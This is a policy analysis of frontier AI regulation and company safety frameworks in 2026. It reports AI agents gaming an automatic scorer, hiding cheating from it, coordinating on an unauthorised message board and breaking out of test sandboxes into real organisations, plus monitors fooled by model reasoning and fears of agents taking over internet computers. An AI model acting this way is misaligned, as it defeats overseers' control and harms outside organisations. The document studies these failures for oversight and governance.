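So far SB 53 does much more to make developers publish their safety plans than to check that they follow them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation came from an outside group, which fits that prediction. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the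 law produces statements of intent, when catastrophic risks call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, is the most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The report argues that governments may lock in bad policies if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law generates evidence that later laws can use. On this view, the law's light duties are a first step, and the state can learn even from a framework that turns out to be wrong.

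That defence works only if the evidence reaches someone who can use it. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider several basic questions unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers. One writer is now at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

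There is still little public evidence. The first anonymised yearly summary of critical incidents is due by 1 January 2027. If companies have reported few incidents because the definition is so narrow, readers may mistake the low count for evidence of safety.

Legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53. In September 2026 California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a state-recognised framework for AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). This should make qualified auditors easier to find, though SB 53 still requires a company only to describe how it uses third parties.

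### New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California's model. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version closely tracks SB 53 but differs in a few important ways, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in the summer of 2026.

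| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Review and changes | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Closely based on California's law | Broadly in line with California's law, plus a yearly audit |
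| Distinctive feature | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | A financial regulator can write detailed rules | Independent auditors check compliance |

New York's main addition is a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department could perhaps use these powers to define a substantial modification, and revise the definition as models change. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend new definitions each year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

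Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They will assess whether the company substantially complies with the law and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and send both to the state.

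At METR's median gap of 77 days, a developer would release four or five models between audits, so the audit can't check each one before launch. It could still expose a plan that nobody follows. An auditor in Illinois could avoid repeating the superficial audits at Buncefield by picking one release and asking for the dated results of every test the developer promised in its framework, along with proof that whoever approved the launch had seen them.

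Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard because developers operate in all of them. If so, the strictest feature of each law may matter most. When a company pays for an audit under Illinois law, California officials can read the public report too.

### A plan for the company or a plan for each model?

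In all three states, the main safety plan covers the company as a whole. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating frontier developers this way, as companies, instead of regulating their models one by one.

One reason for it is that a plan about conduct goes out of date more slowly than a plan about a product. A rule that two people must approve any copy of the model weights can hold for ten models in a row, while a claim that the model cannot find serious flaws in web browsers may be false by the next release. Many of the hazards also arise from how a company works rather than from any particular model, such as who can stop a training run, what the company's AI agents can reach on the internal network, and whether staff can raise concerns without losing their jobs. A regulator that understood these arrangements would not have to start again with each release.

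Regulators' definitions also become outdated. SB 53 uses both a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and a test based on a company's revenue. The computing threshold could miss a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently. The revenue test is less likely to become outdated, but it would miss a small firm with a very capable model.

Part of SB 53's appeal is its flexibility. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) described it as a framework that lets companies fill in the requirements as they establish best practices. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise described mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

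But a plan can also last because it is vague, so reviewers should be suspicious of a framework that never needs updating. The sentence "We test each model for dangerous hacking abilities and apply proportionate safeguards" would have been true of a model that could barely write a working exploit, and it could be equally true of one that can break into another company's servers. It would pass every yearly review, but readers would learn nothing from it about the newest model. A commitment such as "We require stronger safeguards when a model solves 60 per cent of these 200 hacking tasks" is much more informative, but only until new models saturate the test.

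The transparency report is meant to supply what the framework lacks, and it can do so for known dangers. But it summarises the assessments made under the framework, so an ability that the framework does not test for will be missing from both documents. Reports from developers below the revenue limit must cover matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but need not cover catastrophic risks.

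Company-level plans are better suited to security, internal access and decision-making, where yearly review seems reasonable, but they are a poor way to describe what the latest model can do. The law could connect these plans to new models with little extra work by requiring each transparency report to list any part of the framework that the new model has made out of date, such as a test on which it scored close to 100 per cent. The company would then have to admit on launch day, instead of up to a year later, that its plan was out of date.

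## Hacking by AI agents in 2026: plans facing capabilities they did not describe

A company can report that its models have outgrown a test only if it has a test for that danger. In 2026, AI models became much better at hacking than past trends suggested, and some broke into the systems of real organisations while taking tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both had frontier safety frameworks in force at the time. OpenAI's covered hacking but did not describe anything like the attack its agents carried out, and Anthropic's main framework had no threshold for hacking.

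### The jump in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a clear improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one simulation that no other model had completed, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

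In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one score and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. Someone extending the trend in March would have expected a model this good in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

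The estimate mostly measures exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations together recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but some of them were also spending far more on looking for flaws. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

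### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test in separate sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate a model from other systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

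Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said agents had been using such message boards in training since May.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their findings cannot show whether a better plan would have prevented the attack.

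### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records. It found three incidents by the following day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each incident, a model was taking a hacking test built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the internet connected, and the model broke into a real organisation:

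- Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems but stopped once it recognised that they were real.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

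In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. AISI separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during an AISI test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The models in Anthropic's four incidents had each acted alone, unlike OpenAI's agents.

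### What the plans covered

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force during the Hugging Face attack. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect five days before the company announced Mythos Preview, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

| | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Two thresholds, "High" and "Critical" | No threshold |
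| Groups of agents | "Colluding with oversight models", as a subject for research | Not mentioned |
| Harm during internal testing | Models that could bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" | Sabotage that raises the odds of "a later global catastrophe", but not harm to outsiders from a test |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

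OpenAI required safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment" of models at the High level. Its earlier models had already reached that level, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026). But it is unclear whether a test with more than a thousand agents counted as deployment.

Anthropic's policy had four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI and one for automated research. The company covered hacking elsewhere, in its separate compliance framework for California and in tests included in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, not because the policy required it to. The restriction was cautious, but it rested on the company's judgement at the time, and the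 policy had no published limit on hacking that outsiders could hold the company to.

*Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, suggested that leaving hacking out of the February rewrite had been a mistake, especially as Anthropic already knew about the model. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview that month, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The commentary also raised the possibility that Anthropic had deliberately moved the problem out of the policy and into its restricted-access programme.

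These plans have three kinds of gaps. A plan may describe a hazard that arrives before the safeguards are ready, describe one that then takes an unexpected form, or omit the hazard entirely. A single event can expose more than one kind of gap.

### A named hazard that arrived early

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not yet published safeguards for that level, and its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

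OpenAI slowed model development but did not stop it completely. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. It is unclear whether this complied with the framework, because the wording leaves open whether a level that OpenAI "cannot rule out" counts as one the model has reached.

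OpenAI was rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, apparently without having published the new version.

A reviewer could have checked for this kind of gap in January by asking OpenAI when it expected a model to reach the Critical level and when the safeguards would be ready. There was enough evidence for a rough forecast. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025. But a forecast based on the trend alone could have been seven months late, so the reviewer would also have needed to ask about the safety margin.

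Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin, with tests that were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even if effective compute grew sixfold. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict the size of the margin with its methods.

At the ninefold yearly growth used earlier, a sixfold buffer covers about 9.8 months of progress. It has to cover both an unexpected jump and the time until the next tests:

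| Unexpected jump | Time between tests | Total | Does the buffer cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 77 days (2.5 months) | 9.5 months | Yes, barely |
| 7 months | 6 months | 13 months | No |
| 13 months | 77 days (2.5 months) | 15.5 months | No |

The comparison is rough, because effective compute does not track hacking ability closely. The drawback of a larger margin is that the company would have to add safeguards to models that may be a year or more away from needing them. But a reviewer could at least ask whether the margin covers a jump as large as the one in April.

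### A named hazard in an unexpected form

OpenAI had named the danger of a model escaping its sandbox, but it had not described hundreds of agents working together to cheat on a test and attacking another company in the process. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models and described them in system cards. But it had never tried a hacking test that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no intended solution within the permitted area. It acknowledged that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents.

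A reviewer probably would not have anticipated them either, but could have asked how many barriers separated each test from the internet and which agents nobody was monitoring. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which its models could use tools.

Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring as part of a major security effort. "What this work missed was evaluations", it wrote in August. A test with only fictional targets had seemed low-risk, so the mistake was more like the one at Buncefield, where planners wrongly excluded a known hazard, than a failure to foresee a danger nobody could have imagined.

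Checking a sample of the records would probably not have been enough. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its test transcripts after the tests had finished. In its July search, it found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A random 10 per cent sample would have had about a 53 per cent chance of missing all six (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). Checking every record promptly might have uncovered the January incident before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February.

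### A hazard the plan did not name

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for agents that cooperate with each other, and its rules for adding hazards make such omissions likely. To become a "tracked category", a hazard must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement makes sense, because a company cannot set a useful threshold for something it cannot measure, but it excludes any danger for which nobody has yet devised a test. OpenAI can put such dangers on a research list, where its commitments are weaker.

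The severity criterion can exclude early warnings. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack was far less severe, but it showed that agents could cooperate to get around OpenAI's controls.

A reviewer can check for hazards that a safety plan does not name by examining how the company looks for new ones. The EU Code of Practice already requires this search. The reviewer could ask who collects and reads reports of near misses, and how a finding gets into the plan. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically.

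Anthropic must also explain in each Risk Report how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. A reviewer could have applied those criteria and asked why hacking had no threshold. Anthropic might have had a good answer, for example that even a serious hack would fall short of the catastrophes its policy is about. Outsiders could then have judged that answer before April.

### Stopping when a result is surprising

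A plan can also require a pause when a result is surprising, even if the model has not reached a threshold. For example, a company could predict its next model's hacking score and set a limit that it expects the score to exceed only 5 per cent of the time. If the score exceeds the limit, testing stops until someone outside the team has checked the sandbox and looked for an explanation. A model seven months ahead of trend might well trigger this rule.

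The rule could also trigger too often. If the company set a separate limit for each of 20 independent tests, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its limit by chance, there would be at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A single combined score, like Epoch AI's, would cause far fewer false alarms.

Pausing after a surprising result is practical, as Anthropic showed when it stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. But a rule requiring a pause works only if somebody sees the surprising result. OpenAI's agents were using message boards from May, and a pause then could have prevented the July attack if someone had noticed the boards and recognised what they meant.

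### Can reviewers judge the procedure instead?

Several of these checks do not require foreseeing a particular capability. A reviewer who had never imagined agents sharing a message board could still have found that some agents were running without monitoring. This is the main argument for reviewing a company's procedures, because a plan for containing, monitoring and stopping models can be sound even if its writers do not know what the next model will be able to do.

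Many of the companies' own fixes are general, which supports this argument. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before each test. It also asks them to check beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, whether the model can escape from the sandbox.

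The objection is that a procedure vague enough to cover every future capability cannot be tested and would pass every review, as a vague framework could under California's law. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges this drawback of flexible standards, because one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called flexibility the fundamental design principle of the policy's February rewrite. Specific thresholds can be vague too. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the wording of the High threshold for hacking, partly because AI might greatly help human hackers before it automated their work.

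The objection is right about loosely worded procedures, but a company can write more precise ones:

| Too vague to test | Specific enough to test |
|---|---|
| We monitor our agents | Monitoring covers every run in which an agent can execute code, and staff get an alert within 30 minutes |
| We run tests in secure environments | Two independent barriers separate each test from the internet, and someone checks both before it starts |
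| We look for new risks | Every three months, outside experts propose ten hazards, and the company publishes its reasons for leaving any of them out |
| We pause when necessary | Testing stops if the combined hacking score exceeds the predicted limit |

A reviewer could test the monitoring by staging incidents without warning the staff who respond to alerts. If the staff caught all of 20 staged incidents, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 incidents and no misses, the upper limit would fall to about 5 per cent.

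Anthropic has run its monitors on the transcripts of its real incidents. Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. A safety plan that listed only "monitoring" would not have revealed this weakness.

Specific procedures can limit the harm a model does on the company's own computers, even when the company did not expect the model's abilities. But they help much less in deciding what safeguards the public needs once the company has released the model.

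### Would biology tests catch a sudden jump?

The gap matters more for biological weapons than for the incidents of 2026. When a model hacks something during a test, the company should have a record of what it did. If a released model gave someone crucial help with a weapon, the company might see only a conversation that looked like ordinary research, so it depends more on testing before release whether the model can give such help.

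Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

In November it again concluded that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

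The higher threshold changed between April and July. In April, it applied to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, a model had to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the damage needed only to be comparable to that of COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so results from before and after are hard to compare.

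The tests would give more warning if abilities improved gradually. In 2024, Anthropic thought the lack of reliable safety margins posed little risk because capabilities were growing fairly smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The jump in hacking ability is a reason to want those predictions now, although it doesn't prove that AI abilities in biology will jump too.

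Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the project 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). If its success at each step rises to 95 per cent, it completes the project 77 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only the whole project would see a large jump and miss the warning that tracking each step could give.

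Testers cannot safely carry out a whole weapons project, so they have to rely on tests of its parts. These tests should help them notice gradual progress, but they could still be surprised if the model's main weakness was in a step they did not test. A reviewer could ask Anthropic which steps its tests leave out, and what it would do if a model did well on all the others. Anthropic could apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

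## US testing before release: review within weeks

The US government has a way to test AI models before their developers release them, but it covers only models that may be very good at hacking. President Trump created it by executive order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. American testers can have the model itself for up to 30 days before release, whereas the EU's AI Office may receive a model report on the day of release. A model that suddenly became much better at biology, but not at hacking, could miss the US review.

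### What the order provides

The order, which the law firm Taft summarises in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, required federal agencies to write a classified set of hacking tests and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". It also required them to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

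The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order also assigns tasks to the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models.

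The 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, according to Taft and Pillsbury, though many summaries say it ends at public release. If those partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, public release could come more than six weeks after the window opened. Thirty days is a maximum, so testers may get much less time.

The government had considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Trump pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The median gap between models in METR's log is 77 days, so a 90-day review would often have been unfinished when the next model was ready. A 30-day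 review takes up about two-fifths of that gap.

The agencies had 60 days to act and reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Conner (2026) writes in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders don't know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain's AISI, which also tests American models.

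Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, because publishing how long testers have, who makes the decision and what happens after a bad result would not help anyone cheat.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

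Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI called this the best way to work towards wider access, but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and then unavailable for 19 days.

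Accounts of what changed are vague. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the company had agreed to a set of security commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers could therefore learn little from the case, even if the government's concerns were sound.

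Some observers doubted that security concerns motivated the restrictions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military use of Claude, and suggested that the ban was meant to hurt Anthropic. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation, though OpenAI could limit its launch in advance, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using. Without published criteria or reasons, it is hard to rule out either a real security concern or a grudge.

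### Is this licensing?

The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described this as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

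Conner argues that the government has nevertheless created a licensing system in practice. The order makes cooperation voluntary, but Commerce forced one company to withdraw its best models, and OpenAI restricted one of its own at the government's request. A developer that declines now has reason to fear losing its product after launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made much the same argument. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) wrote that the treatment of GPT-5.6 answered the question of whether the government had singled out Anthropic.

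The strongest legal argument for the official position is that the president couldn't have created a licensing system through the order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that he would need a new law or an existing one that gave him the power, and the order relies on neither. But the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, not the order, and for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence under those controls to export the models.

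Conner has the better argument about how the system works. In the terms used for chemical and nuclear sites, the order requires less than notification, since a company need not tell the government anything. The events of June turned it into something closer to approval. But it lacks most of what makes approval tolerable for a nuclear operator, who can look up the eight criteria for changes that need consent and read the NRC's public explanations of its decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without clear rules.

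### How much testing fits into 30 days?

Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check how long government testers have had with each model. The evaluations described earlier give some idea of what is possible.

| Evaluator | What it examined | Time or amount of testing | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The time horizon of a single model | At least one to two weeks, with about 1,000 runs | Dangers unlike its tasks, such as help with biological weapons |
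| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview in a long simulated attack | Ten attempts, three of them successful | How often it would succeed |
| METR and Redwood Research | The attack on Hugging Face | Six days at OpenAI for three investigators | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked |

The model completed the attack in three of AISI's ten attempts. This shows that it can do so, but not how reliably, because the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Testers may need only days to show that a model can do something dangerous, but they need many more runs to show that it can't, or that a safeguard nearly always holds.

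The EU Code's guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations would take up 28 of the 30 calendar days, leaving the developer two days to fix anything the testers find.

METR's log also shows that the timing of results depends heavily on when evaluators get access. The entry for OpenAI's o3 is dated the day of the launch, so METR must have had the model beforehand. The entry for Mythos Preview came 31 days after Anthropic announced the model, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro came about 11 weeks after its launch. METR's own workload may partly explain the delays. Still, if a 30-day window had opened when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, METR's figure would have arrived a day late.

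Longer reviews also take more people. In comments on a blueprint for AI regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test before release would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released a model every 77 days, that would make about 24 releases a year. If each review took 30 days, CAISI would be testing two models at a time on average, which seems manageable for a well-funded agency. If each took 90 days, it would be testing almost six at a time, usually including at least one from every company.

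The institute suggests that with so few companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of how real attackers work. But they would be less independent if officials wanted a particular result for political reasons, as Transformer suspected in June.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals to replace this improvised system, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, such as Illinois's audit requirement.

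| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
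| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as a bipartisan bill. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has dropped this provision from the revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The government would mostly step in when it already had reason to think a model was dangerous, so much would depend on the quality of the independent testers.

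Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The Act would at least require a public legal basis for delaying a model. But if every advanced model needs approval, so do the cheaper companion models and minor updates that make up many releases, unless the regulator exempts them. The EU's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one would be a useful addition.

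Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The internal tests matter because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Resident evaluators would also have more than 30 days, because they could follow a model through training and use the last month to check what had changed. But evaluators who spend years among a company's staff could come to share their assumptions, as HSE shared the operators' view of pool fires at Buncefield. Moving evaluators between companies would help prevent this.

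The draft would also let CAISI set bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. Suppose CAISI allowed time horizons to double no faster than every six months. A company whose best model had a horizon of 27 hours could reach 54 hours after six months, instead of the 86 hours it would reach at METR's latest doubling time. Such a limit would be very difficult to enforce, because METR's estimates for individual models are so uncertain that a company could dispute almost any finding that it had exceeded 54 hours. Computing power is easier to count, but a company could stay within a limit on it and still advance its models' capabilities faster by improving its algorithms.

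Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and think its biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. Rules about access, staffing and the power to stop a release could remain useful after such growth, but any specific test written into them now would probably be outdated.

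### Slowing down to the speed of review

If reviewers can't keep up with developers, the other option is for developers to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, with no better motives, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet.

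Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not propose to halt training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

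His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

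Others in the industry supported the idea. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

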